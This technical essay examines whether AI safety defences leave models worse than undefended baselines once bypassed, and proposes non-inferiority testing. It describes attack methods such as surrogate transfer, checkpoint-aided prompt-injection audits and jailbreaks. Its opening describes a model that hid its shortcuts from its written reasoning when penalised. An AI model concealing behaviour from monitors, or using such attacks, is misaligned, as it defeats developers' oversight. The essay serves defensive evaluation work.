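A training signal can also suppress the evidence of bad behaviour more than the behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop in open discussion did not mean that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

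A developer who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The overfitting account explains little about this case. A more direct explanation is that the model was penalised for mentioning a shortcut, and one way to avoid the penalty was to leave out the mention.

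A standard test can miss this kind of side effect, as with the inoculation cues described earlier, but this one appears without anyone supplying a cue. The model's reasoning has become a less reliable guide to its behaviour in ordinary use, which matters most to developers who read that reasoning as a safeguard.

### While the defence works, and after it fails

Most of this evidence supports the claim that a working defence can raise another risk. Song, Weng, Meng and their colleagues all measured models with their defences intact, and Google's accident also happened while the defence was working. The fallback assumption is about what happens after an attacker defeats the defence. The misread digits come closest to testing it, because the attacker gets past robust training by making changes that the model was trained to ignore. Even there, the robust classifiers did worse than the undefended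 one only when the attacker used the same fixed images on both.

But the two claims are connected, because bypassing a trained defence leaves the model's weights unchanged. Suppose an attacker beats a robust classifier with image changes larger than those it was trained to resist, and it then mislabels images as often as an ordinary classifier would. It still reveals more about its training data than the ordinary one, so it is worse overall by the size of that extra privacy leak. None of these studies measured both harms together, but the conclusion follows if the bypass removes all of the defence's benefit and none of its side effect.

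The break-even share then takes a simple form. Let B be the harm that the defence prevents while it works and S the harm that its side effect adds, on a common scale. The on state has harm h0 − B + S and the off state h0 + S, so

p* = (B − S) / B = 1 − S/B.

If a defence prevents 10 units of harm and its side effect adds 2, it stops being worthwhile once more than 80% of attackers can bypass it. If the side effect adds more harm than the defence prevents, the defence is a net loss even when nobody can bypass it. Choosing the units is difficult because there is no obvious way to weigh a mislabelled photograph against a patient's privacy.

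An attacker who edits the weights to remove the defence may or may not remove its side effect too. Meng and colleagues' experiments suggest that the two can be at least partly separated. They identified between 52 and 165 neurons, small units inside the network, that pushed the target risk and another risk in opposite directions. In all five cases tested, keeping these neurons' weights fixed during training removed at least 35% of the increase in the other risk, and the defences still met their targets. In the model whose failures to refuse had risen from 37% to 50%, the rate fell to 42%. Developers could use this method to reduce side effects before release. But if training can reduce the side effect while keeping most of the benefit, an attacker's edit might also remove the benefit and leave the side effect in place.

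## When a defence makes attacks easier to find

A defence's side effects can also help an attacker directly by making a working attack easier to find. A defence can change how much searching it takes to find an attack without removing the attack itself.

A working attack on a language model almost always exists. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf and Avnery (2023) prove within a simplified mathematical framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can trigger it more reliably. Safety training that makes harmful answers rare but not impossible therefore leaves such prompts in place and protects people only by making them hard to find.

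### A defence that helps at first

Suppose that each attempt on the reference model works 5% of the time. The protected model starts out stronger, and a first attempt works only 1% of the time. But its responses show attackers how close they came, so each further attempt is 1 percentage point more likely to work than the one before. The chance that at least one of the first k attempts works is

1 − 0.95^k

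for the reference model and

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × … × (1 − k/100)

for the protected one.

| Attempts | Reference model | Protected model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 43% |
| 20 | 64% | 90% |

In this invented example, the protected model does better than the reference model for the first eight attempts and worse from the ninth. Attackers eventually succeed against both, but they need 20 attempts on average against the reference model and only about 12 against the protected one. The fallback assumption therefore holds only for attackers who give up early. A tester who stopped after five attempts would recommend the defence, but that would be good advice only if the developer could limit every attacker to eight attempts, which is difficult when people can open new accounts.

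### Attacks built on robust classifiers

An attacker who can't inspect a target can build an attack on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Early evidence that a defence can make this easier came from image classifiers. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 1,000 photographs so that a surrogate would put each one in a chosen wrong category, then tested them on other classifiers. The classifier ResNet50v2 put 15.3% of the photographs in the chosen category when the surrogate was an ordinary one, and 64.5% when the surrogate had been trained to withstand very small changes to images. For ViT, a classifier with a very different design, the rate rose from 3.9% to 33.4%.

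Springer and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers often rely on different patterns, so an attack tuned to one may not work well on another. Making a classifier slightly robust leads it to rely more on patterns that the others also use, which makes it a better guide for designing attacks on them. When the classifier was made too robust, attacks designed on it transferred less well to ordinary classifiers, perhaps because it had begun to ignore patterns that they depend on.

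In these experiments, the defence made other people's models easier to attack, but not the robust surrogate itself. The result doesn't contradict the fallback assumption for the defended model, but it does mean that an ordinary classifier can become less safe because someone else has published a defended one.

Defended classifiers may also be vulnerable to attacks built on other defended classifiers. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) built attacks on eight small classifiers and tried them on sixteen larger ones. Half of each group had gone through adversarial training. The table shows how many of the attacked photographs the targets still labelled correctly.

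| Attack built on | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifiers | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust classifiers | 26.6% | 13.2% |

An attacker who can choose the surrogate would pick a robust one whether the target is robust or ordinary, and the robust targets would then be right only half as often as the ordinary ones. On these figures, the protected models are weaker than the reference, so the fallback assumption fails for attackers who have no access to the target.

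However, the robust targets were less accurate before the attack, correctly labelling 64% of unaltered photographs on average, compared with 78% for the ordinary targets. The attack lowered accuracy by 51 or 52 percentage points in both groups, so the gap afterwards is about equal to the accuracy already lost to the defence. The attack also changed pixels by up to 16/255, eight times the limit used in the robust models' training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that changes this large can spoil an image for almost any classifier, whether or not the classifiers share a weakness.

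The defence still helped considerably when attackers made smaller changes to the images. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models, limiting changes to 8/255 for small photographs and 4/255 for larger ones. On the small photographs, the most effective attack caused errors 98% of the time in ordinary targets and 29% in robust ones. On the larger photographs, the error rates were 71% and 36%.

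These robust models were still weaker than earlier tests had suggested, because those tests used only attacks built on ordinary surrogates. On the small photographs, the best attack built on an ordinary surrogate raised the robust models' error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best one built on a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2.

### An audit that used training checkpoints

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training turns it from undefended to defended. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) gave an automated attack access to these checkpoints as well as to the final weights. They audited StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a language model to ignore instructions hidden in the material it reads. The table gives attack success against three models with SecAlign, based on 50 samples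 each.

| Model | Undefended | SecAlign, standard search | SecAlign, longer standard search | SecAlign, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98% | 32% | 32% | 84% |

The paper describes this as a rise from near zero to as much as 96%, though the model that reached 96% had started at 18%. The longer standard search took as many steps as the audit but gained little, so most of the audit's gain came from the checkpoints.

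SecAlign was therefore far weaker than its developers had reported, but the audit gives no evidence that it left any model weaker than the undefended version. The audit never succeeded more often against a defended model than the standard search did against the undefended one, and the same was true of StruQ. Attacks on undefended models already succeeded 98–100% of the time, so success rates could barely have risen even if a defence had made a model weaker. A shorter search could have revealed such a change, but the defended models took more steps to break than the undefended ones.

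The attacks the audit found can also help repair the defence. Yang and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of Llama further on 30 examples containing these attacks. When they repeated the audit on 20 other samples, it succeeded 50% of the time, down from 100%. Extra training on attacks from the standard search lowered the rate only to 85%.

### Recognising harm as a weakness

The attack in *Safety Paradox* needs only one text message to a chatbot. Across 30 open-weight models, its success rate correlated at 0.80 with how accurately the model judged whether a request was harmful. This doesn't establish that good judgement causes the weakness, because newer and larger models are better at most things, including following an attacker's complicated instructions.

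A retraining experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained some copies of four models to judge harm more accurately, and trained others with random rewards, which made their judgement worse. They then tried the attack on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Better judgement | Worse judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.1% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.8% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
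| Falcon3-7B | 19.6% | 31.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 90.3% | 24.4% |

If a developer added the training in judgement as a safety mechanism, the protected models should be compared with the originals, and all four did worse than their originals under this attack. The differences are too large to put down to chance for Falcon and Llama, but not for the two Qwen models. The fallback assumption therefore seems to fail for Falcon and Llama, unless some other attack already worked as well on the originals. The researchers tested the retrained models only with this attack and plain requests, and trained each version once.

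Whether safety training as a whole leaves a model weaker is a different matter, and the study has no matched models without it. The paper's own formula suggests that such models could easily be worse. Let p be the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a plain request. Let J be the rate at which it flags harmful answers divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. The formula gives the attack's success rate B as

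B / (1 − B) = J × p / (1 − p).

Safety training tends to lower p, the share of plain requests a model answers, but raise J, the factor by which an attack multiplies the odds of an answer. Suppose p is 2% and J is 50. The attack then succeeds about half the time. A model that never learned to refuse might answer 90% of plain requests, so nobody would need the attack.

Harm recognition also doesn't explain all of the attack's success. The full attack worked 93.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a part of it that doesn't use the model's judgement worked 82.5% of the time on its own.

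### Defences that only hide the guidance

Testers can also make the opposite mistake and think a defence is strong when it has only made attacks harder to find. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how changing each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by altering every image at random before classifying it. The attack then fails to find small changes that would fool the classifier, even though they still exist.

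Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks designed to work around this, they broke six of the seven completely, reducing accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and broke the other partly. Adversarial training, which leaves the gradient usable, kept 47% accuracy. The broken defences did little better than an ordinary classifier, so their users were mostly no worse protected than with the reference model, but were harmed if they had relied on protection they didn't have.

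Athalye and colleagues list several signs that the search for an attack has stalled. One is that attackers with full access to a model do worse than attackers without it. Others are that allowing larger changes to an image doesn't make the attack more successful, that the attack sometimes fails even when the changes are unlimited, and that random guessing finds attacks that a guided search misses.

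A Llama model that Meta released with an updated version of SecAlign showed the first of these signs. A standard search with full access to its weights found no working attack, but an attack that Yang and colleagues had developed on a related model worked 63.9% of the time without access to the weights. Stalled searches can also make the fallback assumption look true when it is false, because they understate how weak the protected model is.

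### What developers can withhold

Developers can keep checkpoints, model weights and filter scores away from attackers, or hide that a defence exists. How much this helps depends on what else is public. When Yang and colleagues gave the attacker only the undefended and defended versions of Llama, with no checkpoints, the attack still succeeded on 18 of 20 samples. A developer who has published both versions therefore gains little by withholding the checkpoints.

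Keeping the defended model private is not always enough either. Wang and colleagues studied other image purifiers like AID-purifier and found that attacks built on one public purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against others the attacker had not seen, although the attacker did have access to the classifier behind them. Results for language models were more mixed. The attack that worked against Meta's model was built on another Llama model, while attacks built on Mistral and Qwen models failed completely.

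Keeping secret whether a defence exists seems to help developers very little. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much accuracy developers lose by disclosing this to attackers who can choose among all nine attacks. The loss was zero on small photographs and 0.18 percentage points on larger ones. To gain those 0.18 points from secrecy, the developer would have to run an undefended classifier about 12% of the time, because otherwise attackers could assume that a defence was there.

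Withholding materials can hinder outside auditors much more. Without checkpoints, an auditor running the standard search on SecAlign would have reported attack success rates of 6–32%, when the real rates were 84–96%. Without the undefended model, an auditor cannot test the fallback assumption. Developers could share both with auditors in confidence. Saving the checkpoints takes storage but no extra training, so the main drawback is the risk of a leak.

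## How to test whether a mechanism falls back to the baseline

A developer who keeps the undefended model can test the fallback assumption directly by attacking both that model and the defended one. The result means little if the two models differ in anything besides the mechanism, so most of the work is making sure they match before the first attack.

### Listing the off states

The tester starts by listing every way an attacker could remove, bypass or reverse the mechanism. If the mechanism is refusal training in an open-weight model, an attacker could edit the weights, use a jailbreak, or combine the model with its base version to push it towards harmful answers. An attacker would need access to the developer's servers to remove a filter on a hosted chatbot, so the list for that filter might contain only ways to bypass it or misuse its score.

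Each entry needs a sign that the mechanism is off, chosen before the tester looks at any harm results. Russinovich, for example, accepted an attack only if it cut refusals far enough, and then checked whether the answers contained fatal flaws. If a weak attack leaves the mechanism running, a tester without such a rule may mistake the on state for a safe off state.

Predicting what a failure would look like also helps. *Breaking the Assumptions* did this for all six of its defences before anyone inspected the data. Erase-and-Check, one of the six, deletes text from the end of a prompt to expose a harmful request. If a jailbreak's harmful intent is spread through the whole prompt, deleting more text should make no difference, and the average attack success rate was 13.16% at all three settings.

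### Building the reference model

For a filter or wrapper, the reference model is the same system with the component disconnected and every other setting unchanged. It is easy to change another setting by mistake. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how many refusals a guardrail accounts for, found apparent changes of 43 to 51 percentage points between runs that looked like repeats but were different experiments. In one case, some runs had an extra system message that was not part of the defence's recorded configuration.

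If the mechanism consists of training, the reference model needs its own training run from the same checkpoint, with neutral examples in place of the safety examples and the same later stages. Removing the safety examples without replacing them would give the reference model less training, which could itself change its behaviour.

The developer should also train several copies of each model, because two copies can differ just from the order of the training examples. Testing one copy of each on thousands of prompts measures the difference between those two copies precisely, but another training run might give a different result.

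With these models, the tester can make four comparisons:

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reference model and on state | Harm the mechanism prevents while it works (h0 − h1) |
| On state and off state | What an attacker gains by switching it off (h2 − h1) |
| Reference model and off state | Whether the fallback assumption holds (h2 − h0) |
| Reference model before and after the same weight edit | Effects of the edit itself |

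The last comparison matters only for attacks that change the weights. An edit meant to remove refusals may also damage a model's other abilities. Applying the edit to both models keeps that damage from being mistaken for an effect of the mechanism. Russinovich's four conditions followed this pattern.

### When no reference model exists

Drug researchers face a similar problem when an effective treatment exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows them to use earlier trials to estimate what the placebo results would have been. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that this estimate depends on the constancy assumption, that the established treatment works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones.

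An outside tester who lacks the reference model can use substitutes, but has to make a similar assumption. Using two is safer, one probably less harmful than the missing model and one probably more harmful. If the mechanism's off state is less harmful than both substitutes, it probably passes. If it is more harmful than both, it probably fails. A result between the two leaves the fallback assumption untested.

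A developer who can't afford to retrain a large model could train a matched pair of small ones. This gives a clean comparison, but the result may not hold for the large model. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues' inoculation token worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not consistently in one with 30 billion.

### The same prompts, judge and effort

The prompts need to ask for something harmful, because most models will answer harmless prompts, and including those makes the arms look more alike than they are. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test and found that answering would clearly break the relevant policy for only one of them.

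The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the mechanism does. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, used three judges to score eight attacks. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. In 31 of its 50 final answers, one of the attacked models had only translated the request back into English.

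Using the same judge for every arm isn't enough if it makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate is, on average,

measured rate = t × h + f × (1 − h),

where h is the true harm rate, t is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose both arms give harmful answers 20% of the time and the judge catches 90% of these. If it wrongly flags 5% of the reference model's harmless answers and 15% of the off state's, the measured rates are 22% and 30%. The tester can correct for this by solving for h:

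h = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

For the off state, this gives (30 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 20%.

To estimate t and f, people have to label a random sample of answers from each arm. Error rates from another study are a poor substitute. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automatic judges with human labels on 6,642 answers and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Another automatic judge had already labeled all of these answers harmful, rightly or wrongly, which left out the easy refusals, so the judges would probably do better on ordinary samples. But their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the kind of harm.

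Testers should also attack each arm with the same amount of effort. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack lost by 50 points after they gave the story attack more answers and the rewriting attack fewer parallel searches. Effort can still differ when the number of answers is equal, since one attack may use far more computing power to design each prompt.

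### A fresh attack for each arm

An attack designed for one model may work badly on another, so the tester designs a new attack for each arm, using the same budget each time. The tester then runs every attack on every arm to check whether the searches for attacks were equally good. The table gives an invented example.

| Attack designed for | Success against reference model | Success against off state |
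|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 22% |
| Off state | 24% | 38% |

A tester who used only the first attack would conclude that the off state was 8 points safer than the reference model. But the best attack against each succeeds 38% of the time on the off state and 30% on the reference model, so the off state is 8 points worse. If the second attack had succeeded 45% of the time against the reference model, the search for attacks on that model would have been too weak, and the tester would need to use the higher figure or search again.

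Copying attacks between arms can make a defense look better than it is if some of the attacks failed. Croce and colleagues describe a standard tool for attacking image classifiers that returns the original image when its search fails. When they copied the tool's output to a defended classifier, its robust accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended one, but many of the images were unaltered. With an attack that altered every image, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%, slightly below the baseline.

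Many attacks also have adjustable settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the best single setting failed on many prompts where other settings worked. Counting a prompt as broken if any setting worked raised the success rate by 18 to 33 points. A tester can count this way as long as every arm faces the same settings.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

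Suppose 25 of 100 attacks succeed against the reference model and 35 of 100 succeed against the model with the mechanism switched off. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.12, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a tester might report no significant difference.

The lack of a significant difference does not show that the mechanism is safe. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 3 points fewer successes to 23 points more. A smaller test would have a wider interval and be less likely to find a significant difference. If a non-significant result counted as a pass, testers could improve their chances of passing by collecting less data.

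Medicine has a test for this problem, called a non-inferiority test. Researchers start by assuming that the new treatment is unacceptably worse, and reject that assumption only if the data rule it out. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies this to side effects as well as benefits. It includes comparing a treatment with no treatment, to show that the treatment doesn't raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. FDA's guidance uses the same logic, but covers only tests of effectiveness.

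The acceptable amount is the non-inferiority margin, M, which researchers fix before they see the data. For a safety mechanism, the off state passes if

upper confidence limit of (h2 − h0) < M.

In the example, the upper limit is 23 points, so the off state would fail the test whether the margin was set at 5 or 10 points. Collecting less data would make the test harder to pass.

### Choosing the margin

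According to EMA's earlier guideline, no single rule for choosing a margin fits every situation. In an example from FDA, earlier trials suggested that an existing heart attack drug lowered the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. Officials decided that a replacement could lose at most half of this benefit, so its trial had to rule out a 1.05-point increase in the death rate.

For a safety mechanism, the break-even share offers a similar way to justify the margin. Let p be the largest share of attackers the developer expects to switch the mechanism off. The mechanism still lowers average harm if h2 exceeds h0 by less than

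M = (h0 − h1) × (1/p − 1).

If the mechanism prevents 18 points of harm while it works, and up to 80% of attackers could switch it off, the margin is 4.5 points. If every attacker could switch it off, the margin is zero, and the model with the mechanism off would have to be measurably better than the reference model to pass.

Some AI researchers already fix margins in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a margin of 2 points when comparing the accuracy of decision models, and recommends a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) used a margin of 3 points in either direction to test whether a method for speeding up language models changed their safety.

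### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the true harm rate is h in both arms. The number of prompts needed in each arm is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × h × (1 − h) / M².

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing an off state that is worse by the full margin to 5%. The 1.282 gives an off state that is no worse a 90% chance of passing. With a harm rate of 25%, this works out as follows:

| Margin | Prompts per arm |
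|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,029 |
| 5 points | 1,285 |
| 10 points | 321 |
| 18 points | 100 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts. With 100 prompts per arm, as in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a tester can only check for increases of about 18 points. Even with that margin, a mechanism that raised harm from 25% to 30% would pass about two-thirds of the time. EMA calls it bad practice to choose a margin that wide because it needs fewer prompts, and advises researchers to acknowledge instead that a trial of feasible size can't settle the question.

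These figures are also fairly optimistic. The EMA and FDA normally allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a treatment, and applying that limit here raises the requirement for a 5-point margin from 1,285 to about 1,576 prompts per arm. If the off state is actually 2 points worse than the reference model, which is still within the margin, a 90% chance of passing requires about 3,660 prompts per arm.

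Rewordings of the same request add less information than new requests, because a model tends to treat them alike. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for data clustered this way. If 1,285 prompts are made up of 257 requests with five wordings each, and results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the prompts give only about as much information as 428 independent ones.

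### Making sure the test can detect harm

Careless work makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, whereas in most experiments it makes the result the researcher wants harder to get. The FDA warns that errors in running a trial can shrink the difference between treatments, and the EMA says a trial may be impossible to interpret if there are doubts about whether it could detect a real difference. In tests of AI models, weak attacks, harmless prompts and an erratic judge can all make passing easier.

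A tester can check whether the test would detect a harmful off state by including a model known to be worse, such as a copy of the reference model with some of its safeguards weakened. If the test shows no difference between this copy and the original, it could not have detected a harmful off state either. The same problem arises if attacks on the reference model already succeed almost every time, as they did in the SecAlign audit. Harder requests or less attack effort leave more room to see a difference.

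### Using the same prompts in both arms

Running the same prompts on both models makes a test more sensitive, provided the analysis compares the results prompt by prompt. SmoothLLM's 14-point increase on Phi-4 in *Breaking the Assumptions*, from 24 successes in 100 to 38, has a p-value of about 0.03 in a test that treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Suppose the prompt-by-prompt results were as follows:

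| | Attack succeeds with mechanism | Attack fails with mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without it | 18 | 6 |
| Attack fails without it | 20 | 56 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 26 prompts whose results differ. If the mechanism had no effect, each of these prompts would be as likely to succeed only with the mechanism as only without it. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then happen about 0.9% of the time (p ≈ 0.009).

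Pairing helps because some prompts work on almost any model and others on almost none. If success against one model were unrelated to success against the other, then with the same totals we would expect about 29 prompts to succeed only against the model with the mechanism and 15 only against the model without it. The paired test would then give a p-value of about 0.05, no better than the unpaired test.

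The same advantage applies to non-inferiority tests. With a 5-point margin, the tester needs about 514 prompts instead of 1,285 if the models are equally vulnerable and only 15% of prompts give different results in the two arms.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If none of the 30 comparisons in that audit reflected a real effect, a 5% threshold would produce 1.5 false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05 / 30, or about 0.0017. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) used this threshold for 30 comparisons of language classifiers.

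Neither p-value, 0.03 or 0.009, passes. The same 14-point increase would pass if 16 prompts succeeded only with the mechanism and 2 only without it, because the p-value would then be about 0.0013.

The Holm correction is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 30, the next with 0.05 / 29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) applied it to 40 tests and labelled which comparisons the researchers had planned in advance.

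If a mechanism passes only when every off state passes its non-inferiority test, the tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because adding tests can only make passing harder. But extra tests also make a good mechanism more likely to fail by chance. If each of ten independent tests has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten is about 35%, so the tester needs more prompts for each test.

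### Measuring the noise

Results can change between runs even when nothing else does. To measure this, the tester runs the reference model twice, or runs the full system on tasks where the mechanism has no chance to act. For example, *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, added a simulated user that gives feedback only after an agent's first attempt has failed, so it cannot affect first attempts. Yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between passing and failing on the first attempt, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling in the model's choice of tokens.

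Safety tests seem to be less noisy. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), 12–58% of responses were identical between runs, because tiny rounding differences could change one token and therefore the rest of the answer. But the judgement of whether the model had refused changed in only 1.0–4.3% of cases, and most of these changes cancelled out.

Two runs can have similar totals but differ on many individual items. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 in a repeat, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. A paired test allows for random changes like these, but not for a shift that affects a whole run. *0%, 45%, or 99%* repeated 18 tests of hosted models on different days with identical settings, and success rates differed by 0 to 10 points, with a median of 2.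 Testing both arms in the same session, and alternating between them, keeps such shifts from affecting only one arm.

Rewording a request often changes results more than rerunning it does. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found that repeated runs changed the result for 0.7–2.7% of items, while harmless rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as repetition. Both arms therefore need identical wording, and a result based on one wording of each request may not hold for other wordings.

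### Effort, types of harm and the worst off state

A single success rate can't show whether a defence only delays attackers. Testers who record the outcome of every attempt can plot how the share of broken prompts grows with effort and see whether the curves for the two arms cross, as they can when a defence guides an attacker's search. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a language-model judge found no harmful answers when Llama 2 answered each of 50 plain requests once, but the attack success rate was 50% when it answered each request 100 times. Longer tests also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. A judge that looked for refusal phrases put the rate at 100%, partly because it counted incoherent and unrelated answers as successes.

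Testers should report results separately for each type of harm and each input channel. If the model in its off state gives 10 points more help with malware and 10 points less with fraud, the average shows no change. Testing four kinds of harm with a 5-point margin takes about 1,285 unpaired prompts per arm for each kind, or 5,140 per arm for all four. Risks such as privacy leaks require different attacks and measures. The library from Waheed and colleagues provides these for eight kinds of risk, though mostly for image classifiers and other small models.

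Attackers will choose the off state that suits them best, so the worst result matters more than the average. But the worst of several noisy measurements tends to overstate the true harm rate. If ten off states all had a true harm rate of 25%, and the tester used a different set of 100 prompts for each, the highest measured rate would be about 32% on average. So the tester should retest the worst off state with new prompts before concluding that the mechanism backfires.

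### What a pass leaves open

A pass covers only the off states the tester listed. Dubiński and colleagues' inoculated models, for example, behaved well until a prompt resembled their training data, and a tester who had not thought of such prompts would have passed the models. A pass also allows harm to increase by up to the margin, and an off state that is worse by exactly the margin still has a 5% chance of passing.

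Future attacks are harder to allow for. A new attack might work equally well on both models, in which case both harm rates would rise but the fallback assumption would still hold, or it might exploit something that only the mechanism added. Developers can't tell which from the old results, but they can find out quickly by running the new attack on both models if they have kept the reference model, the prompts and the judge.
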